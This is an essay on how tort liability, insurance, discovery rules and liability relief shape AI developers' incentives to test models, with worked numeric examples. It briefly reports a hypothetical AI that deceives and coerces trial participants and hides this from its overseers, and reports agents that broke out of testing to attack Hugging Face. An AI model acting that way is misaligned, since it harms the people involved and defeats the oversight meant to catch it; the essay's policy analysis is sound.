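Economists used to treat injurers who escape court and injurers who cannot pay as the same problem, according to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. They call the first problem the "disappearing defendant". The distinction matters for the remedy. If victims win 30% of the time, a court could restore a developer's incentive to test by awarding them about 3.3 times their losses, but larger awards would not change the incentive of a developer that has already run out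 of money.

### Why developers expect to pay less than the harm

Some victims will never know that AI played a part in the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. When many people in several states each lose a small amount, bringing a case may not be worthwhile for anyone. Some harms, such as election interference, are hard to classify as injury or property damage.

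Even a good case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that this slowness partly favours safety, because companies also want to avoid long litigation. Nobody can yet tell which row of the table describes frontier developers, because none of the coordinated ChatGPT cases has produced a verdict.

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) analysed how this affects incentives. Shavell (2005) restates the result that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause engage in risky activities too often and take too little care. His model concerns individuals, though he expects many of the conclusions to hold for companies. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the reasoning to AI. If an accident would already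 bankrupt a developer, a worse accident would cost it nothing more.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a paper on frontier AI and insurance, reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect. However, a company close to bankruptcy may spend more on care than expected, because the money would otherwise go to victims. This matters little when the accident is unlikely.

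Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, but that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on their investors to put in more money. Both have grown several times over since then, so it would now take a larger harm to make them judgment-proof.

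Frontier AI developers would pay damages mostly with their own money. OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Insurance Journal (2025), although one source said the true figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the coverage fell far short of the claims OpenAI could face. By then OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), and both it and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

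*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover all their risks. If a model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, the developer and its insurers could pay only a small fraction of the damages. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms.

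Weil also considers catastrophes so disruptive that courts stop functioning, in which case the developer would pay no damages (*D* is zero). In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he says most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages give developers the least reason to test for the catastrophes that account for most of the expected harm. His claim depends on how likely such catastrophes are, which experts disagree widely about.

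### Competition and overconfidence

Trout and Weil had both argued that judgment-proofness was the main reason frontier developers take too little care. Trout expected to find the same again, but he changed his mind. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He bases this on intuition rather than evidence, but his argument does point to costs that the simple model leaves out.

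One of these is delay. Suppose running the test in the example delays the release and loses the developer $3 million in sales to a rival. Testing and fixing the model now costs $11 million, so the developer releases it untested even though it would pay for all the harm. Most of that $3 million is not a loss to society, because the rival's customers still get a model. Trout cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release.

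Competition encourages developers to test for faults that customers notice, such as invented facts. It gives them much less incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe that mostly hurts other people. Trout therefore expects liability to add the most incentive where harm is large and infrequent and falls on third parties.

Overconfidence can also remove the incentive to test. If the developer in the example puts the chance of a flaw at 10% instead of 20%, it expects to pay $5 million whether it tests or not. With any lower estimate, it does not test, although a court can still make it pay for harm afterwards. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that liability could leave AI development to overconfident companies, because the developers most willing to release a model will be those that judge it safest, however irrationally.

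### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for uninsurable harm early, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation and usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

In his example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug then harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. Multiplying the two gives $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation. The developer might be able to pay $2 billion, though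 it could never pay the $1 trillion that a catastrophe would cost.

The example is simplified. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award would have to be. If only one deployment in ten led to a near miss and a judgment, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer $200 million on average. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which could bankrupt many developers and bring back the original problem.

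Punitive damages also face legal barriers. Most AI accidents will not involve the provable malice or recklessness that these damages require, and courts dislike punitive awards that are a high multiple of the compensation, which here is 200. Weil acknowledges both problems and says that state courts or legislatures could change the rules. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, warns that such awards may violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which a statute could not fix.

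The jury's 0.2% estimate is the weakest part of the scheme. If the jury said 0.4%, the developer would owe another $2 billion, and nobody can reliably choose between the two figures. Trout expects estimates to vary so much between courts that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety work. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate catastrophic risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair point about regulators, but it does not help a developer decide what to test, because the jury produces its number after the release, while a regulator can publish its estimate in advance.

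Weil also accepts that the scheme works badly if catastrophes arrive without smaller accidents first. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he conceded that developers might eliminate the small accidents that trigger punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the award partly on how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, which requires a second estimate about as hard as the first.

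The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that near misses happen, since an agent that escapes its test could presumably do more damage elsewhere. But Weil's scheme applies only after a victim sues and wins ordinary damages, and Hugging Face has not sued.

Trout proposed replacing the jury's estimate with a fee. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government programme that covers uninsurable disasters, and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would pay more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as most respondents are honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Developers would know the fee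 before training starts, but the survey method has had little testing, and the experts could all make the same mistake.

### Insurers as a source of pressure to test

Insurance can turn the risk of a distant lawsuit into a yearly premium. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to find out how well a developer tests, charge careless developers more, and refuse to cover the worst ones.

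The developer that can pay only $350 million has little reason to buy a policy covering the full $500 million. If it did not test, the policy would cost at least $10 million, while the same risk without insurance costs it only $7 million. The other $3 million would cover damages it could never have paid itself. Shavell gave a similar example in 1986, in which seven-tenths of a person's premium would go on liability he would otherwise escape. Both Shavell and Weil therefore consider compulsory insurance. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer that could not convince an insurer or its investors could not deploy the model.

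If the law made this developer buy full cover, the effect on testing would depend on whether the insurer could verify the test and the fix. If it could, it would reduce the $10 million premium to almost nothing, and the developer would spend $8 million to get the reduction. If the insurer could not tell tested models from untested ones, it would charge the same either way. The developer would then have no reason to test, which is worse than having no insurance, when it would at least have $7 million at stake. Shavell identified this danger in 1986.

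Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. Trout (2025) finds that insurers' monitoring most plausibly outweighs it where companies already take too little care. He thinks frontier AI developers take too little care to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Developers would not voluntarily buy enough insurance against such accidents, and existing policies exclude much of the risk, including war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

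Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). A single insurer could pay for safety research that benefits every developer, and no developer could leave it for a more lenient competitor. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, as some of the largest technology companies already do for other risks. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market, but he says he completed the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

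Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurers to reduce their customers' liability without making the models much safer. They base this on cyber insurance, where insurers had little data on attacks and judged their customers' security from questionnaires. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often did not make insurance cheaper. Insurers that asked harder questions risked losing customers. Some insurers supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case victims used the findings in court.

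Trout agrees that this happened, and supports transparency laws to make it harder. But he says cyber insurers have improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on certain protections. AI insurers could go further by attacking a model themselves to see how it fails. He also argues that insurers can price rare disasters with very little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved far more accurate than the government's estimate of one per 20,000.

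Trout argues, as a fallback, that even crude premiums, based on a developer's size or how widely it deploys its models, would slow reckless growth. That may be true, but such a premium doesn't reward testing, because it is the same for a tested model and an untested one. Insurance can increase testing only if insurers can judge the tests, and they have not yet shown that they can do this for catastrophic risks. Better information might help, and Tufts Now (2026) argues that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price.

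Insurers also worry that a failure in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. *The coverage gap* cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but could not price a failure of that kind. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds instead, which would spread the loss among investors who forfeit their money if a defined disaster happens.

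### When liability delays useful products

More liability can leave society worse off, because developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model would earn its developer $9 million and give users a further $30 million of benefit, but cause $10 million of expected harm even after every worthwhile test. Under strict liability the developer would lose $1 million by releasing the model, so it would cancel a model that would make society $29 million better off. Under negligence it would release the model, because it had taken reasonable care and so would not be liable for the harm. This is why van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is more likely than negligence to hinder useful innovation.

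Weil would keep strict liability and have governments subsidise the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. In this case, a subsidy of slightly more than $1 million would be enough. But the government would have to work out which models deserved it, which is also hard to do before release. Weil adds that some delay is desirable, as in the first example, where the developer should wait for a test that prevents more harm than it costs.

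Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout's review of the research finds that more liability can encourage or discourage innovation, and sometimes has little effect on product safety.

Companies that buy AI can also cause delay. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for most American commercial insurers, published forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts that businesses will adopt AI more slowly if they cannot insure it. A hospital might then turn down a useful diagnostic model even if the developer had tested it thoroughly.

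## How test results can be used against the developer

In the worked example, a test cost the developer $2 million plus the price of any fix. The test could also expose the developer to a lawsuit. If a developer finds a flaw, releases the model anyway and the flaw then hurts someone, the test result may be the victim's best evidence. Companies argue that liability can therefore discourage testing, and that they need some legal protection before they will look hard for problems.

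### How a victim gets hold of a test result

In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In federal court, a party can demand anything relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged or the burden would be disproportionate to the case. A family suing over a chatbot could ask for the developer's safety evaluations, engineers' emails about them, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Trade secrets are not exempt, though judges often order the other side to keep them confidential. An outside evaluator can receive a subpoena too, and its confidentiality agreement with the developer does not excuse it from complying.

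Once a developer reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant evidence, and courts can penalise it for failing to do so. A developer that wants no damaging record therefore cannot safely rely on deleting files and has to avoid creating the record.

A bad test result helps prove negligence, because it shows that the developer knew about the danger and had a chance to respond. It can also help show the malice or recklessness that punitive damages usually require. In Grimshaw v. Ford (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy who was severely burned in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and the court treated them as evidence that Ford knew of the danger when it sold the car.

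California allows punitive damages against a corporation only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. A report that reached the board is therefore more useful to a plaintiff than one that stayed with a junior engineer. Under the White House Accord, an outside auditor's reports go to a committee of the board. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, the Accord does not require companies to publish those reports. Plaintiffs can still obtain unpublished reports through discovery. If a company ignored its auditor's warning, the report could help prove that its directors knew about the problem.

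More thorough audits would produce more evidence that could be used against the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, almost all of which a plaintiff's lawyer would want. Boards and executives would receive the full reports, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get summaries.

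The same records can help a developer that tested competently and fixed the flaws it found, because they are evidence of reasonable care. The risk is greatest for a developer that knew of a flaw and didn't fix it, or fixed only part of it.

### What privilege and Rule 407 protect

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981). Suppose a safety team sends the company's lawyer a memo reporting that a model gave dangerous instructions in 40 of 100 attempts. A victim's lawyers probably cannot get that memo, but they can question the team under oath about the test and can usually obtain the logs.

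A developer might try to extend the protection by having its lawyers commission the test. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia still ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. Pre-release testing looks even more like ordinary business, particularly when a developer has promised the tests in a published safety framework.

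A developer can lose attorney-client privilege over a document by sharing it. Most federal appeals courts do not let a company show a privileged report to a regulator and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. A developer also normally cannot rely on a privileged report at trial while withholding unfavourable ones on the same subject.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars an injured person from using safety improvements that the defendant made after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. For example, if a developer stops its chatbot from giving medication advice after a user dies, the user's family cannot offer that change as proof that the old design was defective.

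The rule has large gaps for a developer worried about its test results:

- It does not cover tests that the developer ran before the harm.
- Most federal courts do not apply it to an investigation after an accident, as opposed to the repair that follows.
- The victim can use the improvement for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes this.
- It limits what a party can use at trial, so the victim may still obtain the documents in discovery.

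The timing of a safeguard change also matters when one model harms many people. If the developer makes the change in March after one death, a person harmed in June by an older version could use the change as evidence, because it came before their injury.

State courts follow their own rules of evidence. California bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later safety changes to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California state court, so the families suing OpenAI may be able to use its later safety changes to support their strict liability claims.

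### Why ignorance can be the cheapest option

In the worked example, a developer that loses 30% of cases expects to pay $3 million if it does not test, and $8 million if it tests and fixes any flaw. Suppose it tests but leaves any flaw unfixed. With the test result in evidence, victims win 90% of the time and the court doubles their damages to $1 billion. The developer then expects to pay $2 million for the test and $18 million in damages (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × $1 billion), or $20 million in total.

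| What the developer does | Victims of an untested model win 30% of the time | Victims of an untested model always win |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $3m | $10m |
| Tests and fixes any flaw | $8m | $8m |
| Tests and leaves any flaw | $20m | $20m |

The threat of discovery gives a developer that has already found the flaw good reason to fix it, because the fix costs $30 million and leaving the flaw would cost $90 million on average. But the threat also gives a developer a reason not to look for the flaw. It would refuse even a free test, because a 20% chance of having to buy the $30 million fix costs it $6 million on average, while staying ignorant costs only $3 million.

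Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, an injurer that pays for all the harm will investigate a risk whenever the information is worth its cost. Under negligence, an injurer can gain by knowing less if courts ask only whether it took proper care given what it knew. If courts also ask whether it should have found out more, it has a reason to investigate.

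Courts can therefore make it costly not to test by treating the failure to run a reasonable test as negligence in itself. The last column of the table shows what happens if they do and victims of an untested model always win as a result. Not testing then costs the developer $10 million, so it chooses to test.

American law already partly does this, because negligence covers dangers that a defendant should have known about. In Borel v. Fibreboard (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. However, many courts treat failure to test as part of a claim about the product's design or warnings, not as a separate claim, and the victim must still show that a proper test would have made a difference. That is easy in the example, where the test always finds the flaw, but harder with real language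 models, because tests of them miss flaws.

The rule also does not help victims who lose their cases for other reasons. If only half of them could prove that the model caused their injuries, not testing would cost the developer $5 million, still less than $8 million. Courts also need a way to decide which tests were reasonable. If every developer avoided the same awkward test, industry custom would not count against any of them, although under the T.J. Hooper decision a court could still find the whole industry careless.

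A legislature could require developers to publish what their tests find. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Polinsky and Shavell modelled companies that choose whether to investigate their products. For any given amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better because customers can use what the company knows. But companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, since they can keep quiet about bad results, and the extra information can make voluntary disclosure better for society.

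The paper finds the same trade-off under negligence. The trade-off disappears under strict liability, because the company pays for the harm whether or not customers know about the risk. This result assumes that the company pays, which is doubtful when victims cannot trace an AI harm to a developer or the developer cannot afford to compensate them.

Discovery works like mandatory disclosure, except that it happens only after an accident, so it probably also discourages developers from testing. A law that required developers both to test and to disclose the results would avoid this problem, as long as someone could check that they had run the tests properly. The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes a related approach by letting courts hold missing test records against the developer.

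### Whether AI developers have held back tests or reports

Outsiders would struggle to notice if a developer avoided a test for legal reasons. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The public often cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

The test incidents of 2026 are consistent with the theory but do not prove it. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of similar incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Fear of lawsuits could explain these delays, but so could slow investigations, embarrassment or poor monitoring.

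PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations targeted in these incidents never noticed. Such an organisation cannot sue unless someone tells it what happened, and the developer's logs may be the only evidence. A developer that never checks its logs therefore avoids claims that a more careful developer would face.

A case about Meta offers more direct evidence of a legal motive, though it concerns social media research and not tests of AI models. In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect certain communications between Meta's lawyers and its researchers, applying an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. She found evidence that the lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted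 any findings.

Schwarcz and Wolff describe a parallel in cyber insurance, where insurers' lawyers discourage written findings. But AI developers publish many unflattering results in the safety assessments that accompany their models, so legal fear evidently does not stop all testing or disclosure. It may still affect which tests developers run and how they write up the results, but none of these examples shows a developer cancelling a test of a frontier model to avoid liability.

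### Protecting the report while leaving the victim's claim

If the problem is that test records can be used as evidence against the developer, a legislature could protect those records, for example with a new privilege for audit findings, and still let victims sue. Whether this would make models safer depends on what developers do with results that courts can't see.

With an absolute privilege, victims in the example would win only 30% of the time, even after the developer found the flaw. Ignoring the flaw would again be cheaper than fixing it, so the developer would run the test but safety would not improve.

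The privilege is more useful if a fix removes only part of the danger, which is common with language models. Suppose a $10 million fix cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. Victims who can use the report still win 90% of the time, because it shows that the developer knew about the remaining danger. The court does not double their damages, however. After finding the flaw, the developer expects to pay $10 million + 0.02 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $19 million. It has a one in five chance of finding the flaw, so a free test costs it $3.8 million on average. Staying ignorant costs $3 million, so the developer refuses the test.

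If the privilege keeps the report out of court, victims win 30% of the time, and the developer's cost after finding the flaw falls to $13 million. The average cost of accepting the test falls to $2.6 million, so the developer accepts the test and pays for the fix.

A legislature could withdraw the privilege from developers that fail to act promptly on what they find, as some states do for environmental audits. That would preserve the benefit of the partial fix without protecting a developer that did nothing. It would not help if the fix cost $30 million, because the developer would refuse the test again.

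Even a conditional privilege deprives victims of evidence that might have won their case, though they keep the right to sue. A narrower privilege could cover the auditor's opinions and recommendations while leaving the test logs open to discovery. Victims with good experts could then reconstruct much of what the auditor had found, but developers would have more to fear.

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. Nobody can sue a company for monitoring its systems or sharing threat information as the Act permits. Sharing the information with the federal government does not waive any privilege, and the government cannot release the information under public-records laws. Regulators generally cannot use it to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities.

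The Act does not excuse the conduct that caused an incident. If OpenAI shared details of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, the Act could stop Hugging Face from suing over the sharing, but Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in and seek OpenAI's original records in discovery. The Act therefore does little for a developer that is mainly worried about what those records contain.

It also covers only part of what AI testing might find. Its definition of threat information includes software vulnerabilities and methods of attack, but not a chatbot's tendency to encourage self-harm. This matters for Gold Eagle, a federal initiative in which AI developers, security firms and infrastructure operators work together to find and fix vulnerabilities. According to FDD (2026), a national security think tank, Gold Eagle relies on companies to share information about model behaviour as well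 as new vulnerabilities. The think tank expects companies to hold back if disclosure creates liability.

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the 2015 Act's protections are the basis for this kind of voluntary sharing. The firm noted in September that the protections would expire at the end of the month, but Congress passed a stopgap that keeps them in place until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035.

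An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would create separate protections for cooperation on AI security, including an affirmative defence. Companies would have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before jointly delaying or limiting AI work. Companies that received information would have to use it for security and have controls against other uses. The notice requirement suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about antitrust law, so the amendment may not address lawsuits by injured users.

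Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would be protected only if they followed established best practices, and the protection should not create a "liability gap", presumably meaning harm for which nobody is liable. They present this as a way to increase the supply of auditors, who might otherwise turn down work that could get them sued.

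The proposal would remove one obstacle to outside testing, the auditor's fear of liability, without taking away a victim's claim against the developer. But its stated condition concerns the auditor's conduct and does not require the developer to fix anything. Protecting the auditor from lawsuits would not by itself keep the audit report from being used against the developer in court, so a developer that feared the report would still have a reason to refuse the audit.

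On 12 November 2026, officials of the Super Intelligence Force, an AI policy task force that Trump had set up in October, urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The officials thought that agencies' existing standards for regulatory action might be out of date and might deter companies from sharing important information. An unnamed administration official described the recommendation to Bloomberg, whose story Shorouk News reported in Arabic in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

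The official described the recommendation as concerning action by regulators and did not mention private lawsuits. Federal agencies could not bar private lawsuits just by changing their own enforcement policies. The recommendation would not bind state attorneys general either, including the eight who sued OpenAI in October.

Which companies would benefit is less clear. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA reports that the task force discussed helping critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. In both accounts, relief would go to a company in Hugging Face's position and not necessarily to the developer whose agents attacked it. Bloomberg's source, by contrast, presented the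 policy as an incentive for AI companies. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) reports that the government's statement also left open whether the protection would replace or extend the 2015 Act, and whether reporting would be voluntary.

In the worked example, the developer pays damages only to victims, so the recommendation would not change the figures. It might persuade a developer to report incidents if the developer mainly fears a federal penalty. But reporting an incident to an agency could alert victims and waive privilege over the report, which would make private lawsuits more likely to succeed, so a developer's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible.

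Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, had taken a firmer line in October. He said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). According to Axios, the administration's existing framework for advanced models has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that happen before release. Mandatory reporting would partly fill that gap, but Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning suggests that a duty to report incidents, without a duty to look for them, could discourage companies from looking. Congress would also need to require developers to monitor their tests.

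## Forms of liability relief and the behaviour each rewards

A rule that keeps an audit report out of court still lets the victim sue. Other proposals weaken the victim's claim itself. They sound similar but have very different effects, which are easiest to see by applying each to the same lawsuit.

Suppose a private body has tested and certified a developer's model. A criminal then uses the model to plan a chemical attack at a train station, which injures bystanders and causes $40 million of losses. The criminal has no money, so the bystanders sue the developer for negligence. Ordinarily, they must prove that the developer was careless, that its carelessness caused their injuries, and that the harm was foreseeable.

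Software companies normally disclaim liability in their terms of service, as the policy writer Dean Ball describes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Such terms would not help this developer, because the bystanders never accepted any. It would need a legislature to grant protection, which could take at least six forms.

| Relief | What the bystanders must prove | What they can still discover | Who bears the $40 million loss |
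|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | That the case falls within an exception, such as intentional harm | Little or nothing, if the judge dismisses the case early | The bystanders |
| Affirmative defence | The ordinary case, but they lose if the developer proves it had a valid certificate | Evidence about the certificate, and often about the rest of the case | The bystanders, if the developer proves its defence |
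| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The ordinary case, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption | Everything relevant, including test logs | The developer, if the bystanders prove their case |
| Recklessness threshold | That the developer consciously disregarded a serious risk | Everything relevant, especially what the developer knew | The bystanders, if the developer was merely careless |
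| $10 million cap on damages | The ordinary case | Everything relevant | The developer pays $10 million and the bystanders bear $30 million |
| Ban on punitive damages only | The ordinary case | Everything relevant to compensation | The developer, if the bystanders prove their case |

Where the bystanders bear the loss, some of it would in practice fall on their health insurers or on public programmes.

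Legislatures have granted immunity before. Grey, who writes on laws that displace tort claims, lists federal protection for gun manufacturers, and for airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An affirmative defence can have almost the same effect. The developer must prove it had a certificate, and a bystander who sues can argue that the certificate covered a different version of the model. But a valid certificate protects the developer however careless it was.

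The first version of California's SB 813 offered such a defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, called this "near total immunity" because the defence excluded only intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. When a car kills a pedestrian, the family cannot hold either the company or the developer liable.

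Immunity and an affirmative defence both reward a developer for getting and keeping a certificate, but give it little reason to look for problems the certifier missed. The committee thought that companies using a certified model might deliberately avoid looking for such problems, so that nobody could show they had intended any harm.

A rebuttable presumption protects a developer much less than a defence does. It may add almost no protection in a negligence case, where the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. SB 813's author later agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a plaintiff could overcome with admissible contrary evidence. Expert testimony that a careful developer would have run another test might be enough. Requiring "clear and convincing" evidence would help the developer far more. Neither version would directly answer a strict liability claim.

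The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, told the committee that courts can already consider whether a company met a certifier's standards. If that is right, the presumption mostly gives formal weight to an argument developers can already make. It has one advantage over immunity, which is that a developer still has a reason to act on a warning from its certifier, because the bystanders can use an ignored warning to overcome the presumption.

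Under a recklessness threshold, liability depends on what the developer knew. A developer that tested its model for help with chemical weapons, found that it gave such help and released it unchanged would be at serious risk of liability. A developer that never ran the test could say that it knew of no such risk, and would probably win unless the risk was obvious. The threshold therefore rewards developers for not testing, unless the legislature offers it only to those that do.

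A cap on damages gives a rich developer the same incentives as one that can pay no more than the cap. With a $350 million cap, even the richest company would act like the developer in the worked example that can pay only $350 million. It would not pay for a test, but it would fix a flaw that someone else found for free. With a cap below $300 million, it would not fix the flaw either, because the fix would cost $30 million and the damages would average less than that.

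Banning only punitive damages does the least harm to safety. A developer that found the flaw and left it in place expected to pay $90 million, because the court doubled the damages. Without the doubling, it would expect to pay $45 million, still more than the $30 million fix. The ban would change the decision only if a fix cost between $45 million and $90 million, and a fix above $50 million would not be worth making because it would cost more than the harm it prevented. But the ban would also rule out Weil's plan to use punitive damages after near misses.

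### Relief for taking part, for passing and for fixing

A legislature could grant developers liability relief for taking part in tests, passing them, or fixing the problems they reveal, and each condition rewards different behaviour.

In the worked example, a developer whose victims win 30% of the time expects to pay $3 million if it does not test. If taking part in a test earns full immunity, the developer pays only the $2 million for the test, so it joins. The test finds the flaw one time in five. Fixing the flaw would cost $30 million, and with immunity ignoring it costs the developer nothing, so the developer leaves it in place. The model is as dangerous as before, and its victims lose the $3 million they would have recovered on average.

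If the developer must fix any flaw to earn the relief, joining costs it $8 million on average and staying out costs $3 million, so it stays out and does not test. The public gets no extra safety from this offer either, but at least victims keep their claims.

Requiring a pass has the same effect here, because the test is perfect and a flawed model can pass only after the developer fixes it. Immunity for passing would be worth nothing to the developer, since a model without the flaw harms nobody. Real tests miss flaws, so a model can pass and still hurt people. Developers then benefit from immunity for passing and have a reason to prefer a lenient certifier.

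A fix may also remove only part of the danger, so a model might still fail a strict test after its developer had made every improvement worth making. A legislature could reward the improvements instead of the score, but someone would then have to decide whether they were good enough, which is close to the question about reasonable care that juries answer now.

### Relief for a danger that no test can find

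Relief that requires a fix can still attract a developer if it also covers harm that the developer cannot prevent. Suppose the model has a second danger that no test can find, which costs the developer $2 million in expected damages whether or not it tests. The legislature offers immunity for both dangers to any developer that tests for the first and fixes it.

Without the offer, testing and fixing pays only if victims of the first danger win at least 80% of the time. The offer adds $2 million to what the developer saves by testing and fixing, which lowers that threshold to 60%.

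| Chance that victims of the first danger win | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing and fixing without relief | Cost of testing and fixing with relief | What the relief changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $5m | $10m | $8m | Nothing, because the developer still does not test |
| 70% | $9m | $10m | $8m | The developer now tests and fixes |
| 90% | $11m | $10m | $8m | The developer saves $2m for something it would have done anyway |

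At 70%, the relief leads the developer to spend $8 million, which prevents $10 million of harm, but victims of the second danger lose $2 million in compensation. At 90%, those victims lose the same amount and the relief makes nobody safer.

If victims have a 30% chance of winning, the offer is too small. Relief is worth only as much as the liability it removes, and this developer would not test for relief from less than $5 million of other liability. A legislature could instead make it easier for victims to win, for example by requiring developers to disclose evidence. If that raised the chance to 65%, the developer would accept the original $2 million offer. If it raised the chance above 80%, the developer would test without any relief. The trade therefore works best where liability is fairly strong but not strong enough to make developers test without relief.

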